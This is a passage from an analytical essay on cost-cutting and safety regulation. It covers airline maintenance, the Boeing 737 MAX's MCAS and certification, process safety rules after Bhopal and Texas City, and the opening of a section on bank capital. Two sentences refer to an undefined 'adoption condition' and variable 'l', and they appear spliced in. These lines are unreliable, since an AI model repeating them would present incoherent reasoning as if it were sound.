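A uniform interval would have made it harder for one airline to fall behind, but it would also have required some unnecessary work, such as the engine overhauls that airlines safely postponed. More frequent greasing might not have prevented this crash either. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dried residue had blocked the passage that carried grease to the threads. The NTSB also criticised the aircraft's design, which is a matter for certification. The Boeing 737 MAX later brought certification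 back to public attention.

### Outsourcing and oversight up to 2026

After the ValuJet crash, airlines contracted out even more work. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that outside firms received 64 percent of major airlines' maintenance spending in 2007, up from 37 percent in 1996. Much of the heavy maintenance went abroad, where inspections are harder to arrange.

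Deaths did not rise as airlines outsourced more maintenance. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no passenger flight under the FAA's rules for larger airlines had an accident that killed more than one person. That period ended when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, an accident unrelated to outsourced maintenance. Better cockpit equipment and training could have masked some decline in maintenance, but they probably could not have masked a large one for 16 years.

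Regulators have been slow to give outside repair shops the same scrutiny as airlines. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to propose drug and alcohol testing for safety-critical workers at foreign shops. The FAA issued the final rule in December 2024 and gave the shops three years to comply. Since 2018 it has also required larger airlines to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. These systems extend the management-based approach and still depend heavily on what an airline reports about itself.

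An airline can also follow an approved maintenance schedule whose inspection intervals turn out to be too long. In November 2025 an engine tore off a UPS cargo jet during takeoff from Louisville, and the crash killed 15 people. The NTSB's preliminary report described fatigue cracks in the engine's mount, which was not due for its next detailed inspection for thousands of flights.

Federal rules and inspections seem to have kept the largest airlines fairly safe even when they were losing money. They were less effective for small airlines, loosely supervised contractors, and slow wear that an airline could miss between checks. Cost does not explain which maintenance got worse. Airlines reduced expensive engine overhauls without measurable harm, while ValuJet and Alaska Airlines lost aircraft after failures in cheap, routine tasks.

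## Cost avoidance on the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline decides how to maintain its aircraft but cannot change their design. The FAA must approve every new American airliner design before passengers fly in it, and its rules bind all manufacturers alike. Competition can still affect safety because the rules leave many choices to the manufacturer. Boeing made several of these choices on the 737 MAX while trying to catch up with a rival, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

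Much of the public evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff collected about 600,000 pages of records, but they also wanted to persuade Congress to change the law, so the records deserve more weight than the staff's characterizations.

### Competition with the A320neo

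In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's chief competitor, launched the A320neo, a version of its existing single-aisle jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing expected to respond with an entirely new aircraft. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737.

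That spring the head of American Airlines reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only Boeings for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family, half of them neos. It also agreed to buy 200 Boeing 737s, 100 of them a re-engined model that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing announced that model, the MAX, in August.

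Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst at the Teal Group, estimated that developing a 737 with new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. An updated aircraft can be as safe as a new one, so the $7 billion difference was not a saving on safety. But updating the 737 meant that Boeing had to fit large engines to an airframe from the 1960s and keep the aircraft similar enough to the old 737 to satisfy its customers.

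### Why simulator training mattered

The FAA sets five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft. Level B requires only a computer course and no simulator time. Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX so that airlines could move their 737 pilots to the new model quickly and cheaply. Airbus could not offer those airlines such an easy switch, because their pilots would have had to learn a different aircraft.

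In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken 7 or 8 percent of that profit. Boeing could afford that, but other airlines also cared about training. If Boeing had owed the same discount on all 3,600 aircraft it had sold by 2017, the total would have exceeded Aboulafia's estimate for the whole re-engining.

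The contract shows what avoiding simulator training was worth to one customer, but it does not prove that Boeing made any particular design choice because of it. A 2013 decision shows a clearer link between training and design. An engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, already used on Boeing's 787, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. According to the House committee, managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might lead the FAA to require simulator training.

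Boeing also looked for much smaller savings. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours of testing on the MAX's electronics and considered cutting 11,000 hours of other test and simulator work. Even at a hypothetical $500 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $6.5 million, about half the profit on one aircraft.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and farther forward. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It worked in three steps:

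1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.
3. If the sensor still showed a high angle after the pilots had pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, provided they recognised the problem in time.

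The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it. Boeing probably accepted this because it treated the pilots as the backup and assumed they would quickly correct any malfunction. The price of a second sensor can't explain the design, because the aircraft already had one. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

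The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 another employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds, but it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

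Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved that change. He later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had fared. If so, he could not have weighed the danger against the savings.

### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

The FAA knew MCAS existed. Boeing had mentioned it briefly in a 2012 paper listing 201 significant changes from the previous 737. But at a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

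In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. That August, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that the course would take pilots about two hours.

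Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one foreign airline out of simulator training, and told a colleague in 2017 that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". A federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

A separate fault affected an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing blamed its software supplier, although Boeing had tested and approved the software in 2015.

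Boeing noticed the fault in the alert in August 2017 and decided to postpone the repair until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger model. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the first crash. The FAA had not required the alert for safety, but its acting head told Congress that once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working alert.

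### Two crashes with several causes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic at Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to one of its MAX jets. Nobody noticed that the sensor was miscalibrated. On the next flight MCAS began to push the nose down, and the crew regained control only after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to use the cutoff switches. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

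On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff. MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down, activated four times. The aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346.

Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that they saw Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the crash would not have happened without other factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* sorts the findings into three groups:

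- **Design:** MCAS relied on one sensor, Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond, and it gave them too little documentation.
- **Maintenance:** Lion Air, which like any airline had its own reasons to save on upkeep, failed to detect the miscalibrated sensor.
- **Crew:** The pilots had gaps in their training, worked together poorly and had to deal with many alerts at once.

The investigators also rejected photographs that the mechanic offered as proof of the repair, because they showed a different aircraft.

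Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is a weak explanation for that crash. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours, but his first officer had only 207. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of keeping unreliable maintenance records, but the aircraft had no known technical trouble before its last flight. Poor maintenance is therefore a less convincing explanation for the Ethiopian crash than for the Lion Air one.

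After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, then grounded them three days after the Ethiopian crash. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and so that it would not activate repeatedly. In January 2020 the company recommended simulator training.

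### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. This delegated certification resembles a self-assessed standard, like the rules that let banks measure their own risk. Delegation gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well and frees its own staff for other work.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. The House committee found that at least four delegated employees knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. One had also agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim.

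Much of this may have been legal. Boeing said it did not have to share the test result, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the rules. The House staff acknowledged that some of the failures to disclose information broke no rule. They argued that the rules were at fault if an aircraft model that met them could have two crashes in five months.

New airliner designs are normally required to have a central system that helps pilots rank several alerts by urgency. The FAA also excused the MAX from this requirement after Boeing argued that complying would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

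### Costs avoided and costs paid

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes and the grounding at nearly $19 billion, according to The Guardian. That is about 50 to 95 times the $200 million to $391 million it would have owed Southwest. If Boeing had known that avoiding simulator training carried some chance of a $19 billion loss, saving $391 million would have been worth the risk only if that chance was below about 2 percent. For a saving of $200 million, the chance would have had to be below about 1 percent.

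The comparison oversimplifies the decision. Simulator training might not have prevented either crash if the course had left out MCAS, and Boeing could have used both sensors without changing the training level. Boeing also did not bear the whole loss. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, so in about three months it lost as much as the discount on its firm orders would have been worth.

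Boeing had developed the MAX in response to competition from Airbus. Semafor reports that the crashes helped Airbus pull ahead in aircraft deliveries.

### The door plug and the position in late 2026

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and any one of them could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

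Workers at Boeing's factory did not record opening the door plug, so nobody inspected it after they closed it, as NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains. The investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and also faulted the FAA's supervision. The parts involved were cheap, like the caps missing from ValuJet's oxygen generators, but supervision was expensive.

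The FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025). That is about a quarter of what Boeing had once earned on a single MAX. The FAA also capped MAX production, easing the limit in October 2025. The cap was probably the stronger penalty because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could build and sell.

The criminal case ended without a trial. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026), the Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in return for a deferred prosecution, but pleaded not guilty when the case returned to court in 2023. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme.

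A new agreement in 2025 committed Boeing to another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and let it choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). That November, the judge dismissed the charge, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to reconsider.

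Civil claims have had mixed results. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger. The same month a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for safety failures that led to the door-plug blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Congress tightened certification in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots respond to failures. The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, however. In July 2026 it again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, after eight months in which FAA and Boeing inspectors found comparable production quality, according to FAA (2026).

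On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest MAX model and Boeing's main competitor to the Airbus A321neo. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system and is the first airliner to meet the Act's full requirements. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to update the MAX aircraft already in service to handle false angle-of-attack readings as well.

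## Process safety rules after Bhopal and the Texas City explosion

No American regulator approves the designs of refineries and chemical plants the way the FAA approves airliner designs, partly because few plants are alike. Instead, since 1992 a management-based standard has required owners to control the hazards at their plants themselves. Pressure for such rules began with the gas leak at Bhopal, where the plant had plenty of safety equipment but much of it was out of use.

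### Bhopal

The leak began on the night of 2 December 1984, when water entered a storage tank at the Bhopal pesticide plant, which belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid used to make the pesticide. The liquid reacted with the water, boiled and escaped as gas over the city while residents slept.

A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold and slowed the reaction, but the Bhopal plant had shut it down months earlier. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. The flare, which burns gas off, could not be used because workers had removed a section of its pipe. Both were too small for such a release, so even in working order they might only have reduced the harm.

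The Bhopal plant was losing money. Its pesticide had sold far less than planned, managers had cut staff and maintenance, and Union Carbide was looking for a buyer. The company has always blamed a saboteur for the water that entered the tank, but sabotage would not explain why the tank's refrigeration was off.

The first official count at Bhopal was 2,259 deaths. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 over the next twenty years. Families buried or cremated many victims before anyone counted them, and it is hard to say which later deaths the gas caused.

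A law that simply told the plant to have a flare and a scrubber would have achieved little, since it had both.

### The American rules

Congress first required disclosure. A 1986 law made factories tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they held and report their toxic emissions every year, but it didn't require any particular precaution. Researchers later used the emissions data to test Responsible Care.

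In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required OSHA and EPA to write rules to prevent chemical disasters, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The same amendments created the board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone. OSHA's process safety management standard, which took effect in 1992, protects workers. In 1996 EPA followed with its risk management rule to protect people living nearby. It requires the most hazardous sites to run a similar programme and publish an estimate of their worst possible release. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, estimated that a cloud of hydrogen fluoride could reach 25 miles, an area with 550,000 residents.

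One modification at the Texas City refinery shows how the parts of OSHA's standard work together. When pressure in one unit rose too high, relief valves let liquid and vapour into a steel drum with a 113-foot stack, both from the 1950s, that was open to the air. A safer design would catch the liquid and send the vapour to a flare. In 1997 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, replaced the worn-out drum and stack with similar ones and did not add a flare.

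| Part of the standard | What the company must do | What happened with the drum |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety information | Keep records of how equipment was designed | BP could not produce the original design calculations |
| Hazard analysis | Work out what could go wrong, and review this every five years | The analyses of 1993, 1998 and 2003 missed the danger that a tower would overfill and flood the drum |
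| Management of change | Review a change before making it | Managers later called the 1997 drum a "replacement in kind" |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair equipment | In 2003 inspectors found the drum's internal trays collapsing, and the refinery closed it up without repairs |
| Incident investigation | Investigate accidents and near misses | The drum had eight serious incidents from 1994 to 2004, and the company investigated three |
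| Audits | Check the programme every three years | Auditors in 2001 found many safety tasks long overdue |

An omission in one part of a process safety program weakens the others. Because the hazard analysis at Texas City omitted the risk of overfilling the tower, nobody classed the tower's level gauge as critical, so its maintenance got no priority. OSHA's standard exempts a replacement in kind from review, since swapping a part for an identical one should change nothing. But the new drum was a slightly different size, and Amoco's own policy, which had no such exemption, required a flare or closed system whenever the company made a major modification.

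### The explosion

On 23 March 2005 operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, violating the written procedure. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed 7.9 feet, and its readings had been falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

Liquid then spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to the relief valves. Its weight raised the pressure there from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and the valves opened for six minutes. The drum overflowed, and a geyser of liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a vapour cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors, injured 180 other people and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

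All the dead had been working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there mainly for convenience during a maintenance job across the road. Its own policies required a safety review for each trailer and clearing the area before the restart, but nobody reviewed nine of the ten trailers or cleared the area. Managers also knew beforehand that the gauge was faulty. Moving the trailers or repairing the gauge would have cost very little by a refinery's standards.

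### Why the drum never got a flare

A flare was more expensive, and Amoco repeatedly considered installing one. In 1991 its planners proposed eliminating stacks that vented to the air. A year later they left separate funding for this out of the ten-year plan because neither federal nor state rules seemed likely to require it. OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design followed oil industry guidelines. In 1993 Amoco rejected a $400 million project that would have removed all such stacks and rebuilt the refinery's waste sewers.

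In 2002, engineers designing a new flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough for this drum too. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller one and told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Connecting the drum would never be cheaper than it was then, though it would have cost more than $150,000, because that figure covered only the pipe.

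That summer BP started another project, to meet EPA's limits on benzene, and at first it planned to get rid of the stacks as well. After the estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers cut the project back to what the benzene limit required. Emergency releases did not count towards that limit, so BP dropped the part of the project that would have prevented an explosion and left the drum as it was.

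### Budget cuts and worn equipment

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco, and in 1999 it told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25 percent. Texas City cut its cash costs by about 23 percent in a year. The manager of one BP refinery thought the target was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to meet it in full. Amoco had already been cutting costs for most of the decade, and maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. The refinery's central training staff later shrank from 28 people to 8. Although the refinery had three major accidents in 2004, BP still told it to cut capital spending by another 25 percent for 2005.

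BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and its own investigation did not list them as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. A second inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, covered all five of BP's American refineries. It did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, though it thought BP had not always provided enough. A study BP commissioned in 2002 had "clearly linked" the Texas City refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. There is therefore strong evidence that cuts wore out the equipment, but no strong evidence that anyone knowingly accepted a disaster to save money.

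BP could afford to maintain its Texas City refinery, which was earning record profits in 2004, but its managers were watching their competitors. Solomon Associates, a consultancy, compared refineries on cost and efficiency, but not on the risk of explosions. It found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and the managers set a goal of closing the gap with a 25 percent cut. Yet Texas City ranked 79th of 82 American refineries on Solomon's measure of how much of the time equipment was fit to run. A neglected plant breaks down more often and costs more to repair, so the refinery's high spending may have been a result of earlier cost-cutting.

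### Low injury rates

In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate, about a third of the industry average, was the "best ever". Three workers died at the refinery that year, but OSHA's injury rate leaves out deaths.

Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and strained backs, which have little to do with whether a pipe is about to burst. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, therefore needs its own measures. BP had some at its Texas City refinery but did not act on them. From 2002 to 2004, leaks and other releases from equipment there rose from 399 to 607, and the share of process safety tasks finished on time fell from 95 to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the drop in on-time completion followed a 2003 decision to stop counting these tasks towards bonuses.

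The Baker panel found that BP had misread falling injury rates in this way across its American refineries, and that other companies did the same. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that after the explosion, a policy adviser at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, still answered a union's complaints about safety by citing a refinery injury rate of 1.1 per 100 workers in 2008, against 5 for all manufacturing.

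### What the rule lacked and what OSHA did not enforce

OSHA also used injury rates to decide which workplaces to inspect, although it had concluded after the Phillips explosion that they were a poor guide to disasters. It enforced the process safety standard mainly through planned inspections that could last weeks or months. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine of these in the industries they were supposed to target, which had about 2,800 facilities, and none was at a refinery. States that run their own safety agencies carried out 48, six of them at refineries. The Texas City refinery had received one planned process safety inspection, under a local programme in 1998, and EPA had never audited it.

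Fines did not substitute for regular inspections. OSHA collected $77,860 in fines from BP's Texas City refinery in the 20 years before the explosion. Afterwards its inspectors found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then a record. By comparison, British regulators inspected each of the country's nine refineries every year and spent 80 to 150 days on each.

Many of the failures at Texas City violated the rule as written. The refinery had never completed a required study of the tower's relief system, its hazard analyses left out earlier accidents, and it did not maintain its instruments. OSHA could have caught these violations with more inspections.

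Other failures were legal. The standard required a review when a company changed its chemicals, equipment or procedures, but not when it cut a budget, reduced staff or merged with another company. CSB recommended requiring reviews for those changes too. The standard also didn't ban open stacks. It required companies to follow accepted engineering practice, which in this case meant an American Petroleum Institute guideline that didn't cover overfilled towers.

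The standard also left companies free to choose their safeguards. In 2004 the refinery's managers told the same executive that they would rely on "more people-dependent and operational controls" where they could, rather than buy new hardware. Written procedures are the least reliable kind of safeguard, because people have to follow them correctly every time, even when they are tired. When they restarted the tower, some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A rule requiring an automatic shutoff would have been cruder than the standard, but the shutoff would have stopped the pumps.

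### Why underspending is hard to see

In a hypothetical example, worse maintenance doubles a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Its chance of getting through ten years without an explosion then falls only from about 95 percent to about 90 percent, so a manager could learn almost nothing about how well the refinery is maintained from ten years without one. Few managers stay long enough to find out. Texas City had nine plant managers in about a decade.

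Cutting safety spending saves money immediately, as it does when an airline cuts maintenance. In 1999 the Texas City refinery cut $33 million from its capital budget for safety and legal compliance. If an explosion costs the company $1.5 billion, an extra 1 in 200 chance of one each year adds $7.5 million to its expected annual losses. The cut would therefore be profitable even for a firm that knew the odds, unless the extra risk exceeded about 2 percent a year. In the adoption condition, l is positive but too small to justify keeping the spending.

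Explosions are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so safety specialists try to measure it by counting more frequent events. A lagging indicator records failures, such as leaks or near misses. A leading indicator records whether people have done the work that prevents failures, such as inspecting a pipe on time. At Texas City, the 607 leaks were a lagging indicator and the overdue safety tasks were a leading one. Either would have given BP's directors a better warning than the injury rate did.

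Leading indicators are easy to corrupt, however. Staff at Texas City had a habit of treating paperwork as a formality, marking startup steps as complete when nobody had done them and certifying an outdated procedure as current. A bonus for finished tasks may lead staff to record more of them without making the plant safer. Leaks are harder to dispute, but a company can still fail to record them properly. In 1994 the refinery's log listed a large release from the drum as a much smaller one. The CSB recommended using both leading and lagging indicators and publishing some of the figures nationwide.

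### Accidents since 2005

OSHA started a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007. More inspections did not always prevent accidents. Contra Costa County in California had its own engineers inspect hazardous plants every three years, and the Chemical Safety Board had cited the county's programme as a model. In 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, in the same county, and thousands of residents sought medical treatment because of the smoke. The Board found that Chevron had not acted on its own specialists' advice to inspect such pipes more thoroughly.

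In 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at a Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. The Board again found long-neglected damage to the metal. In 2013, a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Neither agency's list of covered chemicals included the ammonium nitrate stored there, so the failure was in the rules' coverage rather than in inspection.

It is hard to tell whether the rules have made such accidents rarer. Companies report their own accident histories to EPA, usually in plans that they update every five years, and even deaths can be miscounted. OSHA recorded 10 deaths at Texas City in the 20 years before the explosion, while BP recorded 11. A bigger obstacle is that major explosions are rare. If the rules halved their rate at America's 144 refineries from one per 200 refinery-years to one per 400, the country would have three or four in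 a decade instead of seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### The 2024 revisions

This uncertainty matters in the current dispute over EPA's rule. According to EPA's own history, the agency tightened the rule in 2017, dropped most of the changes in 2019 before they had taken effect, and restored many of them in 2024. The 2024 version requires some facilities to study safer technologies, hire outside auditors after an accident, and look for the root causes of accidents. Texas City had lacked much of this, since the refinery's own investigators tended to look no further than the operator's mistake and BP relied on its own auditors.

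On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed another reversal in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Mills and Brogdon (2026) explain in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* that the proposal would remove or weaken the duties on safer technology, outside audits, public information and worker participation. The Office of Management and Budget gives the estimated saving as $235 million to $242 million a year. Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, says the programme covers roughly 12,000 facilities, so the average saving would be about $20,000 a year for each, though a refinery would surely save more than a small site.

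EPA argues that some of these burdens are unnecessary because no specific data show that they reduce accidents. That is a fair demand when a rule targets common events, but when the events are rare, accident records could look the same for decades whether or not the rule works. The agency could get an answer sooner by looking at leaks, near misses and overdue repairs.

The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the change as a proposed rule. Unless EPA finalizes it, the 2024 requirements remain in effect, and companies have until May 2028 to update the plans they file with the agency to comply, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

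## Bank capital rules that let banks measure their own risk

A bank's margin of safety is its capital, which is a sum of money, whereas a refinery's depends on thousands of pipes, valves and procedures and can't be expressed as one number. Many countries have set a minimum for bank capital since the 1980s. The minimum depends on how risky the bank's assets are, and many of the largest banks estimate much of that risk themselves.

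### What bank capital does

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, through the shares they bought and the profits they left in the business. The bank can lend this money rather than hold it as cash. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 92 from depositors and other lenders and 8 from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay 5, only the owners lose money. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the owners lose all 8, and depositors, other lenders or whoever insured them lose the other 2.

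Owners usually prefer to put in less capital. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 that earn 5 percent, and pays 4 percent on what it borrows. With capital of 8, its profit is 1.32, a return of 16.5 percent on that capital. With capital of 4, the profit falls to 1.16 but the return rises to 29 percent. Economists object that the owners of the safer bank run less risk and should accept a lower return, so capital costs less than bankers tend to claim. But most tax systems favour debt, because a bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends. Deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout also let a weak bank borrow almost as cheaply as a sound one.

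Much of the harm from a bank failure is an externality that falls on insurance funds, taxpayers and businesses that lose their credit. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that safety nets such as insurance funds and taxpayer support help to prevent bank runs but also encourage banks to borrow more, and take more risk, than is good for society.

### Capital before and after the 1988 accord

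American banks once held far more capital than any modern rule requires. According to a 1995 history by Berger, Herring and Szegö, their capital fell from more than half of their assets around 1840 to 6 to 8 percent by the 1940s. Most of the fall came before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, so the insurance can explain only the last part of it.

American regulators first set numerical minimums for bank capital in 1981, at 5 or 6 percent of assets for most banks. The minimum did not depend on how risky the assets were. A bank had to hold as much capital against a government bond as against a loan of the same size to a failing company, so a bank short of capital had a reason to sell its bonds and keep the loan.

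In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries, agreed on a formula that did distinguish between assets:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure

The exposure is the amount the bank could lose, usually the size of the loan. Under the first accord, a loan to a company had a risk weight of 100 percent, so a loan of 100 required capital of 8. Basel II, the 2004 revision, gave ordinary home mortgages a standard weight of 35 percent, so a mortgage of 100 required only 2.80. Capital of 8 could therefore support 100 of company loans or about 286 of mortgages.

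The Committee also wanted the accord to reduce the competitive advantage of banks whose home countries let them operate with little capital. But its agreements are not law, so each country has to write its own rules.

During the 1990s large American banks built up much more capital than the rules required. In a 2008 article, Flannery and Rangan attribute this mainly to changes in American law in the early 1990s, which made the government less likely to rescue a failed bank's creditors. Creditors then had more reason to charge risky banks more. They found no sign that banks with riskier assets had more capital before 1994, but a strong link afterwards. High profits in those years also made capital easy to accumulate. Under the adoption condition, cheaper borrowing is a gain that can pay for capital without any law, provided that lenders expect to bear the losses.

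### How banks came to estimate their own risk weights

The 1988 weights were crude. A loan to the safest company in the country needed the same capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, so banks gained by making the riskier loan at a higher interest rate. From 2007, Basel II let banks in Europe and elsewhere replace the standard weights with weights calculated from their own estimates. Under this internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates up to three quantities:

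- the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year
- the loss given default, which is the share of the money the bank would then lose
- the exposure at default, which is how much the borrower would owe at that point

The bank enters these figures in a formula that the Basel Committee wrote. For a company loan of 100 with two and a half years to run and an expected loss given default of 45 percent, the formula gives the following results.

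| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115% | 9.2 |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 0.05% | 20% | 1.6 |

Halving the estimated probability of default from 1 to 0.5 percent cuts the capital requirement by a quarter, and halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent cuts the requirement by a third. Lowering the estimated loss given default reduces the requirement in direct proportion.

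Banks measured their own risk under this standard, but supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it. That was a large job, since many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Default estimates were hardest to check for the safest loans. Among 1,000 borrowers, a default probability of 0.1 percent means an average of one default a year, and 0.05 percent means an average of one every two years. A year without defaults would be common in either case, so a supervisor might need many years of data to discover that a bank's estimate was half what it should be.

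### German loans under two sets of rules

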